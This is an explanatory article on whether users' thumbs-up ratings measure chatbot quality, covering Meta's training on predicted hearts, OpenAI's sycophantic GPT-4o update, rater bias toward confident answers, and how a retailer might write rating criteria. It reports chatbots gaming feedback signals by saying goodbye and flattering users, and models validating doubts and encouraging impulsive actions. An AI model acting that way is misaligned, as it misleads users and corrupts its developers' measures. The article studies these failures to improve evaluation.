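*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of the model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users could react to a character's message with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down emoji. The team trained a model to predict which replies would get a thumbs up. In a small study, this model's comparisons of chatbot versions were similar to those of a reward model trained on annotators' preferences. But the team also found that several of the users' clicking habits made the predictions unsafe to optimise directly.

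Users often didn't rate a clarifying question but gave a thumbs up to the concrete answer that followed. Suppose the retailer's assistant asks, "Do the shoes have a fault?" The shopper says that the heel has come off, and the assistant links to the form for faulty goods. The shopper clicks thumbs up on the link but not on the question that made it possible. Meta's predictor learned to favour long-winded replies over clarifying questions.

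Users also tended to click thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when characters were saying things like "thank you" and "have a good night". The predictor could therefore reward friendly endings and flattery whether or not the conversation had gone well. It also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier and too little to the latest reply.

The balance of thumbs up and thumbs down varied a lot between types of task, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor could use this to predict ratings by recognising the task, without judging the reply. The variation also means that an overall thumbs-up rate can change when the mix of tasks changes. Suppose the retailer gets 90% thumbs up on questions about opening hours and 40% on questions about returns. If each topic provides half of the ratings, the overall rate is 65%. If returns provide 70% of the ratings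 after Christmas, the overall rate falls to 55%, even though neither topic's rate has changed.

Nie and colleagues give no figures for these biases, so it is hard to know how large they were. But reinforcement learning could turn even a modest bias in the predictor into a strong tendency in the chatbot.

The team had seen a related failure with version 12. A reward model trained on user traffic scored version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal traffic did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, the number of people engaging barely changed and the depth of their engagement fell by 2.9%. The team learned that a chatbot could score very well with a reward model without pleasing users more. The result does not show that training on thumbs caused the failure, because annotators' preferences were the main source of reward.

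Meta therefore did not use the thumbs predictor in reinforcement learning, although another team there had trained a chatbot on predicted hearts. Meta used predicted thumbs up only as an additional score for ranking several candidate replies, and kept the best replies as training examples. The thumbs still influenced the chatbot, but it could not keep adjusting its replies to raise that score.

### What users do instead of clicking

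Users who don't click may still show what they thought of a reply by what they do next. Hong and colleagues used simple rules to look for five such signs of dissatisfaction in the same 40,000 sessions, then checked the matches with a language model.

| Sign | What the user did | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Sent nearly the same request again | 10,337 |
| Rephrase | Reworded the request | 4,773 |
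| Skim | Replied too quickly to have read the answer properly | 756 |
| Complain | Objected to the answer | 199 |
| Dismiss | Brushed the answer aside | 187 |
| Dislike | Clicked the dislike button | 65 |

Repeated requests were about 160 times as common as dislikes, but they are more ambiguous. Someone may repeat a request because the answer was useless or because they want another joke. Repeats and rephrasings also miss people who believe a wrong answer, since a shopper who is wrongly told that worn shoes are returnable has no reason to ask again.

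Complaints are much clearer, but they were only three times as common as dislikes. Detecting skimming depends on a guess about reading speed. Hong and colleagues set the rule's limits by studying quick replies that came before a dislike, so it may work less well for users who never click.

Abandonment is especially hard to interpret because the record looks the same whether a shopper gives up or gets the right answer and closes the chat. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, more than 83% of conversations ended immediately after the assistant responded poorly to the complaint, and many of these users had probably given up. To tell whether a shopper gave up, the retailer would need to check what happened next, such as whether the shopper phoned customer service.

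An action that looks positive can reflect disagreement or distrust. In the tool for reviewing papers, users marked as resolved 24% of the comments they had voted up and 41% of those they had voted down. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* suggests that people also used this option to dismiss comments they disagreed with. Asta's developers measured success by clicks on links, partly because people who clicked links were more likely to return than people who gave a thumbs up. But someone may open a link because the report was useful or because they didn't trust it.

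The user's next message can be more informative than a thumb. Nam and colleagues had a language model label the sentiment of developers' messages to Google's coding assistant. It labelled about 8% of messages positive or negative, over 13 times the share of replies that got a thumb. About 7% were negative and 1% positive, perhaps because people have to explain what is wrong to get a better answer but can move on from a good one. When two researchers labelled a sample, the model's labels matched theirs 75% of the time.

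Thumbs and the sentiment of the user's next message mostly covered different replies. Of the roughly 200 replies with a thumb, only 32 were followed by a message with clear sentiment, and there the two signals tended to agree. Sentiment analysis also misses the last reply in a conversation, because no message follows it. A frustrated message may be about the work rather than the assistant. Pasted error messages looked so negative that the researchers had to add a step to remove them.

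*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used a much broader definition of feedback, which included rewording a request or asking for something missing. In 34 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT models, 30 of the users' second messages contained feedback, most of it negative. The gap between this and Google's 8% is probably due mostly to the definition, since a request like "Could you label the y-axis?" counts as feedback even though it expresses no displeasure.

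Human readers identified this kind of feedback fairly consistently, but GPT-4o-mini had more trouble. When it labelled whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained any. A prompt in *Learning through Discernment* (2026) shows why the task is difficult. It instructs a language model not to count sarcasm, settling for an answer, silence or thanks for the effort as a clear verdict, so a retailer should not record a shopper's "Thanks anyway" as a success.

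Even sincere praise can be misleading. In another public collection, from Chatbot Arena, Liu and colleagues found that many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, and users were pleased when it complied.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether negative feedback could improve a model. They took 20,000 conversations from each collection and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the replies that users objected to, with or without seeing the objection. They trained two small models on the rewritten replies. On MT-Bench, a test with 80 fairly short questions, using the objections improved the score in three of four comparisons and made almost no difference in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, using them lowered the score in all four.

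One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, and a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. They conclude that feedback in conversations helps explain what users want but is a noisy source of training data.

### What users know that annotators don't

Users who click thumbs are doing real tasks and usually know what they were trying to achieve. One Google developer wrote to the coding assistant, "Thanks, that fixed the build error". An annotator reading the suggested code might think it looked right, but the developer had run it. Only the shopper, also, knows whether the link to the returns form worked on their phone, or whether the reply answered the question they had in mind.

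Outsiders are not very good at guessing users' ratings. Hong and colleagues asked three people with at least three years' experience in customer service call centres to judge whether users had been satisfied. Each judged 50 replies, half with positive feedback and half with negative. They were right 66% to 74% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They read the same conversations as the users but evidently could not see everything that mattered to them, though some of the errors may come from users who clicked carelessly or were reacting to something else on the screen.

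The clicks also followed patterns that a model could partly learn. Hong and colleagues trained a model on about 17,000 replies that users had explicitly rated, then tested it on conversations from earlier months. It identified 72% of the replies with negative feedback, while none of 26 general-purpose models identified more than 65%. Some of what it learned may be shortcuts of the kind Meta found, such as recognising tasks that attract more complaints.

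Hong and colleagues used a language model to sort 1,000 replies with negative feedback by their main fault. It classed 34% as too wordy or repetitive, 25% as leaving the task incomplete and 11% as containing a factual error. Factual errors may have been uncommon, or users may have missed them. A shopper who doesn't know a store's returns policy, for example, could easily miss a mistake about it.

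## What raises ratings besides the quality of the answer

If thumbs ratings are valid, better answers should get more thumbs up, and changes that don't affect quality should make no difference. Researchers have tested this by changing an answer's tone or its attitude to the user and seeing how people respond. They have also compared people's opinions of an assistant with what it did for them, such as whether it improved their writing.

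### Confident mistakes

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) first examined which faults lower a rating. Crowd workers checked 900 texts, most of them by language models, for ten kinds of error. Other workers gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever standards they thought important. The researchers then estimated how much lower the score tended to be when a text contained each kind of error.

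| Error | Difference in overall score |
|---|---|
| Refusing a reasonable request | −0.95 |
| Ignoring the requested format or length | −0.76 |
| Going off topic | −0.60 |
| Repetition | −0.53 |
| False statement | −0.35 |
| Misrepresenting information in the request | −0.21 |

The other four errors were the rarest and had no measurable effect. These figures are correlations, but a false statement was associated with less than half as large a drop in a text's rating as ignoring the requested format. Either people didn't mind false statements much, or they didn't notice them.

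A second experiment suggests that they often didn't notice. Hosking and colleagues gave five language models hidden instructions about tone. One instruction was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to sound cautious and uncertain. Crowd workers saw only the answers and marked the errors, with guidelines to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a smaller sample themselves. The table excludes refusals.

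| Tone of the answer | Crowd workers reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% of answers |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, although the researchers found the most errors there. Because the researchers chose the tone, this is causal evidence that the instruction changed how many errors people reported. It is weaker evidence about tone alone, since the cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each tone, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers.

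Answers written under an instruction to be assertive got an average overall score of 3.84, compared with 3.75 for answers with no instruction and 2.95 for answers written under an instruction to be cautious. The cautious instruction therefore lowered scores much more than the assertive one raised them. Part of the drop may come from refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction. Across all the answers, the correlation between assertiveness and overall score was 0.68, but people may perceive a good answer as more assertive because it is good.

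The invented retailer could easily have this problem. "Yes, of course! You can return them within 30 days" sounds more authoritative than "I believe we only accept worn shoes if they are faulty". An annotator in a hurry might check the second reply against the policy but accept the first without checking it.

Asking raters separately about accuracy helps, but a poor overall impression of an answer can affect their accuracy ratings too. Hosking and colleagues tested this by including some answers to a different request. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and contradictions in them, although the mismatch caused neither.

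The order of the questions also affects ratings. People who checked for specific errors before giving an overall score gave those errors more weight. The retailer could ask whether a reply matches the policy before asking how good it is.

### Length and layout

In the same data, scores rose with length until the answers became repetitive. This correlation may exist because longer answers contained more useful information. Hosking and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, even though 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. According to the study, this preference was partly due to the answers' length and chatty style.

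Length can also lower a rating, since wordiness was the most common fault in the disliked replies that Hong and colleagues analysed. Developers can keep a preference for length out of training. Han and colleagues made sure that their predictor of hearts on Meta's chatbot correlated little with length, and training on it changed the average length of replies by no more than 2%.

Layout can influence an automated rater. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, used a language model to score business documents that people had written with AI. One group's documents had more headings and sections, and the model tended to score documents with these features higher than human ratings justified. The researchers therefore removed the formatting and rescored all the documents.

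Human raters saw the documents with their formatting, while the model read plain text. In a sample from the first writing task, the human raters rated one group's organisation 0.56 points higher than the other's, while the model's ratings differed by only 0.05. Headings may have swayed the human raters, or they may have made the documents easier to follow, in which case a higher rating was deserved. But human and model ratings also differed on qualities that have little to do with layout, such as whether the proposals were feasible, so the gap does not measure the effect of formatting.

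### Agreement and flattery

An answer can also please users by telling them they are right. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article about why people choose agreeable chatbots, describes 2023 research from Anthropic. Both people and preference models, which predict people's choices, favoured answers that matched the user's opinion. They sometimes chose a persuasive, flattering answer over a correct one.

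Agreement can do harm when users ask for advice about other people. Cheng and colleagues, whose study appeared in the journal *Science* in 2026, examined how sycophantic models affect real conflicts. People who had used such a model were less willing to try to repair the relationship, according to the summary in *Who's in Charge?*

Raters may not recognise this kind of agreement. *What Users Cannot See* collected about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, and had GPT-5.6 answer each post once normally, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Compared with the normal answers, those in both roles offered more comfort. But the friend answers agreed more with the poster's account of events or moral judgement of others, and less often suggested another way to see the situation, while the therapist answers agreed less and suggested another view more often.

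The researchers then asked 94 American adults to rate some of the answers. On a scale from 0 to 4, average helpfulness was 2.73 for the normal answers, 2.87 for the friend's and 2.78 for the therapist's. The difference between the friend and the therapist could be due to chance, and the researchers could rule out a difference as large as half a point. Agreement didn't clearly raise ratings in this study, and people gave similar ratings to answers that differed in a way the researchers considered important.

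The lay raters also often missed agreement when asked to look for it. Two people with clinical training both identified it in 30 cases, but most of the lay raters recognised it in only 18 of those. With so few cases, the true recognition rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The lay raters did notice style to some extent, since they guessed the role correctly 48% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

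Despite the study's title, these raters read other people's posts rather than seeking help as users themselves, and the study did not track what happened to anyone afterwards. Agreement is also sometimes appropriate, for example when someone really has been mistreated.

Hall and Hart had 438 people each choose an important relationship problem in their own lives and discuss it with one of three chatbots. One chatbot supported the person's view, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its usual settings. The article, whose title begins *Does AI encourage lax thinking*, appeared online in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026.

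Lee reports that people who talked to the supportive chatbot enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. The popular model had much the same effects as the supportive one. If Hall and Hart assigned the chatbots at random, as is usual in such experiments, the chatbots caused these differences. However, people can feel they have learned something and write more about a problem without making a better decision, and the experiment did not measure the quality of their decisions.

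### Better writing, lower ratings

Kewenig and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, measured the quality of people's work as well as their opinions of the chatbot that helped them. Each of 297 people wrote two business documents with the chatbot's help. One was a proposal on whether a city should give its employees a four-day week, and the other advised a client on introducing hybrid work.

For their first document, 153 randomly chosen people used a more demanding version of the assistant. Before drafting anything, this version asked them to specify the message, the reader and what they wanted the reader to do. It then suggested ways to analyse the problem, structure the document and deal with possible difficulties, and people chose which to use. The other 144 had an ordinary chatbot beside their document. The table shows how the demanding version changed the results for the first document.

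| Measure | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the writing (1 to 4) | +0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| How helpful people found the AI (1 to 5) | −0.34 | −0.51 to −0.17 |
| How much control people felt they had (1 to 5) | −0.25 | −0.49 to −0.02 |
| Mental load (1 to 10) | +0.75 | 0.38 to 1.11 |

A company that chose between these assistants by helpfulness ratings would have picked the one that produced slightly worse documents. Because assignment was random, the demanding version probably caused both the better writing and the lower ratings. The extra planning may have improved the documents while the extra effort made people like the assistant less, so the result does not show that better writing lowers ratings.

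The low ratings may also have been reasonable. People with the demanding version spent an average of 28 minutes on the first document, compared with 16 for the others. An improvement of 0.09 on a four-point scale may not be worth an extra 12 minutes to someone busy.

But some of the benefit came later, when everyone wrote the second document with the ordinary chatbot. Both groups took about 11 minutes, and those who had used the demanding version still wrote slightly better documents, by 0.07 points. They also gave the chatbot clearer instructions and no longer reported a reliably higher mental load. They had rated the assistant's helpfulness before writing the second document, so their ratings could not reflect these later benefits.

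Three days later, 65% of those who had used the demanding version remembered the topic of their first document, compared with 46% of the others. Only 159 people answered this follow-up survey, so the result is less certain.

The quality scores also have weaknesses. They came from a language model whose overall scores correlated at 0.66 with human ratings on a sample of 107 documents. Human raters saw a larger improvement in that sample, 0.44 points, but the difference in layout may have influenced them. The researchers also had not registered their plan in advance.

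Kewenig and colleagues compare their result with research on teaching, in which students learned more from classes that required active participation but rated them lower. People can take effort as a sign that something is going badly, even when the effort is part of why it works.

### Approval of potentially harmful conversations

*Who's in Charge?* looked for a similar conflict in more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. An automated system labelled each conversation for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, let the AI make moral judgements for them, or let it make personal decisions that should reflect their own values. For example, some users repeatedly asked for the exact messages to send to someone they were dating, apparently sent them, and came back for more.

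The system also checked for signs that the harm had already happened. The table compares the thumbs-up rate for each kind of conversation with the rate for all rated conversations.

| Type of harm | Moderate or severe risk of harm | Harm appeared to have occurred |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above the overall rate | Above the overall rate |
| Moral judgements that weren't the user's own | Above | Well below |
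| Actions that didn't fit the user's values | Above | Well below |

For all three types, users gave more thumbs up when there was a risk of harm. This pattern held across topics, so it does not only reflect people rating, say, conversations about relationships more generously than those about programming. But it is still a correlation, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply, and people eager to take the AI's advice may rate it more generously whatever it tells them.

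The results for harm that had occurred are harder to interpret, because the signs of harm overlap with signs of how satisfied the user was. Evidence that someone had adopted a false belief included messages such as "you've opened my eyes", which a pleased user would write. Evidence of harmful actions often included regret, such as "it wasn't me" after the user had sent a message that Claude drafted. Users who express regret are likely to click thumbs down, but those who regret an action weeks later probably won't return to change their rating. The low thumbs-up rates therefore don't show that users generally notice when such harm occurs.

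The results for moral judgements are especially uncertain. In a separate sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations, the researchers found no evidence that this type of harm had actually occurred. Even the most common type of severe risk appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of those conversations. A serious problem affecting a small group of users could therefore have almost no effect on a company's overall thumbs-up rate.

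The researchers also tested whether a preference model of the kind used in training would reward such replies. They wrote 360 test conversations that invited the AI to take over the user's judgement, then had the preference model choose the best of up to 32 replies. The share of risky replies changed little. The model had been trained to favour honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones, which may be why it showed less of a preference for risky replies than users did in their ratings. The researchers warn that their method of identifying risky replies was inconsistent.

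### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case in which ratings may have made a model worse is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users. It also included changes meant to make better use of more recent data and the model's memory of users.

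Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers, who talked to the model to judge its behavior, said that something about it "felt" slightly off. Some were worried about a change in tone and style, but sycophancy did not come up explicitly in their tests. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in the release process. The company says it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the positive results, and it released the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

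The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided this was unacceptable. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they "may have played a part" in tipping the model towards sycophancy. The company believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable replies and so probably amplified the shift. The memory feature also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

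An invented example shows how a new signal can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a signal based on thumbs gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and thumbs have 20%, the honest reply scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the honest reply scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training now favours flattery. The main signal still scores the honest reply 0.2 higher, but it has less influence on the total. OpenAI has not published its weights.

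A few days before its full account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gave the simpler explanation that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could help with advice people soon regret, but it would help less with false beliefs, since most of the users Claude appeared to have misled kept believing what it had told them.

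Neither account describes an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so the update does not prove that thumbs caused the sycophancy. It is better evidence of the limits of A/B tests. Users may have liked the new version, as the test indicated, but OpenAI concluded that the test lacked the measures needed to detect sycophancy. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy and block future releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the A/B results looked good.

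### Training on hearts

Han and colleagues' experiment with hearts at Meta, also in 2025, gives clearer evidence about cause because the three versions of the chatbot differed only in the weight on predicted hearts.

| Result | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | (baseline) | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | (baseline) | −4% | −16% |
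| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users often reacted with a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye more often, even when the user had only just said hello. When one user typed gibberish several times, the version with the highest weight said goodbye after nearly every message.

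Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, such as "How can I help you further?" In the retailer's case, the assistant might wish the shopper a wonderful day instead of asking whether the shoes are faulty.

Not all the changes were bad. The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation, where a warm tone may be much of what users want. Han and colleagues thought the moderate version struck a healthy balance. They found no repetitive goodbyes in it, although it used the word "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline. They write in their introduction that helpfulness and safety were maintained, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score.

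The live test assigned users to versions at random, so it shows that training on predicted hearts caused the extra hearts. The size of the gain is less certain. The 95% interval for the moderate version runs from about 1% to 19%, and the interval for the other version runs from about 19% to 37%. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treated every request as independent even though one user could send many. The helpfulness scores came from a reward model trained on annotators' choices, so they don't show that users got less done.

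### When a low rating is right

A company has good reason to take low ratings seriously even when its own measures look better, because an assistant can't help people who stop using it. Suppose a demanding assistant improves each document by three points and an easier one improves it by two. If half of the staff keep using the demanding assistant and 90% keep using the easier one, the average benefit across all staff is 1.5 points with the demanding assistant and 1.8 with the easier one.

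Ratings give some indication of who will come back. Han and colleagues compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active in their second week. When the share of replies with a thumbs up was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user stayed were 5% higher. The same increase in hearts was associated with 8% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. They adjusted for how much people had used the chatbot on the first day, but this is still a correlation. Someone who arrives with easy questions may both click thumbs up and come back.

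Companies can reduce sycophancy, but they may lose users to rivals if they do. Lee describes a simulation at Georgia Tech in which researchers played users with delusions in 1,280 conversations with eight models. Telling the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut the number of replies that affirmed a delusion by 73.8%. But in Hall and Hart's experiment, people were less keen to return to the chatbot that challenged them.

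Users may also be right about what they need. Someone who has had a terrible day may want comfort, and a chatbot that questions their account of it could be unkind as well as unwelcome. In the study of emotional support, the experts' training may have led them to value some things more than the person who wrote the post would have. A worker who dislikes spending an extra 12 minutes on a document knows better than the researchers what else they needed to do in that time.

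This argument is strongest when users have the relevant facts. A shopper can judge whether a retailer's assistant was rude or slow. But if a shopper gives a thumbs up because they wrongly believe that worn shoes are returnable, the rating reflects that mistake rather than different interests. They would probably withdraw it after the retailer sent the shoes back. High use doesn't prove that an assistant benefits people either, because they may return to it for confirming what they already believe.

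It is also unclear how long people would dislike a more demanding assistant. Hall and Hart's participants had only one conversation, and a chatbot that challenges people might earn their trust over time. Kewenig and colleagues did not ask again about helpfulness after the second document, when people might have noticed that the earlier planning had helped. The retailer could ask for a second rating after a return is complete and compare it with the shopper's thumbs up or down during the conversation.

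## Defining a good answer for a particular customer

A shopper can give an answer a thumbs up because its tone was pleasant or because it gave them false hope, so the retailer needs its own definition of a good answer. A general definition isn't enough, because businesses that sell the same shoes under the same policy can want different things from an assistant.

### One answer, three verdicts

Suppose three shops share the retailer's returns policy, and all three inspect shoes before approving a refund for a fault. Each shop's assistant answers "Can I return shoes I have worn once?" with the same words: "No, we only take back worn shoes if they're faulty. If yours are, send a photo with the form in your account and we'll refund you."

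| Customer | Thumb | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A discount retailer that wants few contacts with staff | Up | The shopper has an answer and can make a claim without phoning anyone |
| A retailer that wants strict accuracy about its policy | Down | "We'll refund you" promises a refund before anyone has inspected the shoes |
| A luxury brand that cares about tone | Down | The reply opens with "No" and sends a client with a possible complaint to a form |

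The luxury brand might prefer "I'm so sorry if your shoes have disappointed you. May one of our advisers call you today?" The discount retailer would reject that reply because calls take up staff time, and the strict retailer would reject it because it doesn't answer the question.

All three shops have read the reply correctly. An annotator who doesn't know which shop the reply is for has to guess the shop's priorities, so the thumbs up or down will reflect the annotator's idea of a good shop.

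### Deciding what counts as good

The first step is to name the person or group who decides. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) recommends a "small, empowered team" of technical staff and people who know the work. It warns against letting technical staff alone judge what serves a business's customers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) similarly suggests that product managers, salespeople and others close to users help write the tests. The team needs the authority to settle disagreements between departments, because finance may want fewer refunds while customer service wants fewer complaints. At the invented retailer, the head of customer service makes the final decision.

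She first writes down the assistant's purpose: "Settle questions about returns correctly in one conversation, without making shoppers feel accused." She then lists the outcomes she wants. Shoppers should know whether they can return the shoes and what to do next, and they shouldn't have to ask again.

She also lists failures that the retailer cannot accept, however rare they are:

- promising a return or refund that the policy does not allow
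- telling a shopper with faulty shoes that they can't return them
- revealing details of another shopper's order

Annotators can't check every outcome by reading the reply. Anthropic gives the example of an assistant that tells a user it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation. If the retailer's assistant can register returns, annotators also need to see whether it registered the return.

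The next step is to turn the list into acceptance criteria, the written conditions that a reply must meet to count as good. Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations* advises developers to replace "good performance" with something specific and measurable. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* adds that reviewers should see examples of different score levels. Borderline examples are especially useful because they show where the owner separates good replies from bad ones.

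Here is a first version for the retailer.

| Criterion | Passes | Fails | Borderline example and ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the reply about returns matches the written policy | "We take back worn shoes only if they're faulty." | "You can return them within 30 days." | "We don't usually take back worn shoes." Fails, because a shopper could think that staff make exceptions on request |
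| The reply tells the shopper what to do next, if they can do anything | Links to the form for faulty goods | Stops after stating the policy | "Get in touch if there's a fault." Fails, because it doesn't explain how |
| The reply is polite and doesn't blame the shopper | "Sorry, we can't accept worn shoes unless they're faulty." | "You should have tried them on indoors." | "No, we only take back unworn shoes, unless they are faulty." Passes on this criterion, because it is abrupt but not rude |

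A reply gets a thumbs up only if it passes all three. The abrupt reply in the last row still gets a thumbs down because it gives no next step.

A short list helps raters apply every criterion. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators judged language model answers over three rounds and tended to merge several criteria into a few intuitive impressions. They also rewarded dense answers with many references, even when the references were irrelevant or unreliable. *LLJ Cards* (2026) recommends recording the goal of an evaluation, the definition of each criterion and how any new criteria were validated. It is a guide to using language models as judges, but a retailer that hires new annotators will need the same records.

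### Testing the criteria on a pilot set

Two people then rate the same pilot set without discussing it. Anthropic says 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures are a great start, and OpenAI recommends reviewing 50 to 100 outputs from an early version. The retailer could use 50 replies.

The set should include both shoppers who can return their shoes and shoppers who can't. If it included only shoppers who can't, an assistant that refuses everyone would pass. Anthropic faced a similar problem when it tested whether Claude searched the web at the right times. It included questions that needed a search and questions that Claude could answer from memory, because testing only questions that needed a search could reward searching for almost everything.

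The retailer can also test the criteria by planting errors in replies. *RubricCraft* (2026) compares written grading criteria to software tests, which engineers sometimes check by inserting faults into a program and counting how many the tests catch. The retailer could take a correct reply, change "30 days" to "60 days", and see whether both raters reject it. It should also include unusual but correct replies, to see whether the criteria lead raters to reject them.

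Anthropic considers a test task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on it. The raters therefore discuss every reply they disagreed on and try to find out why. They correct the rating if one of them misread a number, and the owner rewrites the criterion if they understood it differently.

Suppose one of the 50 replies is: "We only take back worn shoes if they're faulty. But if you just tried them on indoors and the soles are clean, you can return them as unworn within 30 days. Either way, start the return with the form in your account." Ana gives it a thumbs up because it is polite, useful and sensible. Ben gives it a thumbs down because the written policy doesn't mention trying shoes on indoors.

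The head of customer service asks the returns department, which has always accepted shoes with clean soles. Ben applied the criterion correctly, since the reply went beyond the written policy, but the policy was incomplete. She adds this sentence to the policy: "Trying shoes on indoors does not count as wearing them if the soles are clean." The reply passes under version 2 of the criteria. The assistant had only guessed the rule, so she also adds the sentence to the policy text the assistant uses.

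Some disagreements between raters don't need a new rule, because a rule can increase agreement without measuring the right thing. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) retells how UCLA researchers sorted television programmes by how violent they were. They worked so hard on agreement between raters that their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The retailer could make a similar mistake by defining a polite answer as one that contains the word "sorry". Two raters would agree almost perfectly, but they would have to rate "Sorry, you should have been more careful" as polite.

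Criteria can also be too strict about details that don't matter. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether AI can reproduce scientific results. A researcher found faults in the test, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup, the score rose to 95%. The new setup may account for part of the rise, but anyone who trusted the original score would have greatly underestimated the model.

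When the disagreements are settled, the owner gives the criteria a version number and stops changing them. The raters then judge new replies, because agreement on the 50 pilot replies would partly reflect their memory of discussing them.

### Criteria that change during rating

This procedure assumes that people can decide what they want before the main rating begins. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) argues that they can't fully do this. People need criteria to judge outputs, but judging outputs helps them discover their criteria. The paper calls the resulting changes "criteria drift".

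They observed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and builds automatic checks for them. Nine developers with experience of language models used EvalGen on a prepared task, in which a model extracted the names of things such as companies from 100 tweets. The developers gave some outputs a thumbs up or down, and the tool looked for checks that matched these ratings.

Five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require this of only most names. Another developer noticed that the model sometimes turned the hashtag "#Nike" into the name "Nike", and had to decide whether that was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the developer said.

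Some participants went back and changed their earlier ratings. One participant twice gave an output a thumbs down just to stay consistent with earlier ratings.

The study is good evidence that criteria drift happens, but weaker evidence that it is unavoidable. The researchers supplied the task, so participants had no customer whose purpose they knew. A returns manager who has answered shoppers for ten years may have less to discover about what makes a good answer. The sessions also lasted at most 75 minutes, which left little time for criteria to settle. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would help, because participants were adapting their criteria to what the model produced. They compare this to a court, where new cases keep testing what a law means.

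Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, later looked more closely at how people write criteria for a good answer. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten people who had gotten help from a dietitian or tutor. Each person wrote criteria for three requests in their field after seeing only the request, then added to or revised the criteria after reading three AI answers. Five language models did the same.

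Criteria drift occurred again. Before seeing any answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer should be easy to understand. Afterwards, they added or revised an average of 4.2 criteria on that subject. Some changes corrected a real omission. For example, one dietitian added a rule against recommending the paleo diet or carb cycling after seeing an answer about weight loss that recommended both.

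Other new criteria described what the answers already did. After reading an answer that began by calling a breakfast cereal a poor choice, a dietitian required the verdict to come "right away". That may be a good rule, but the dietitian might have written a different one after reading a different answer. Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask how much of the drift is discovery and how much is overfitting, the machine learning term for fitting a few examples too closely.

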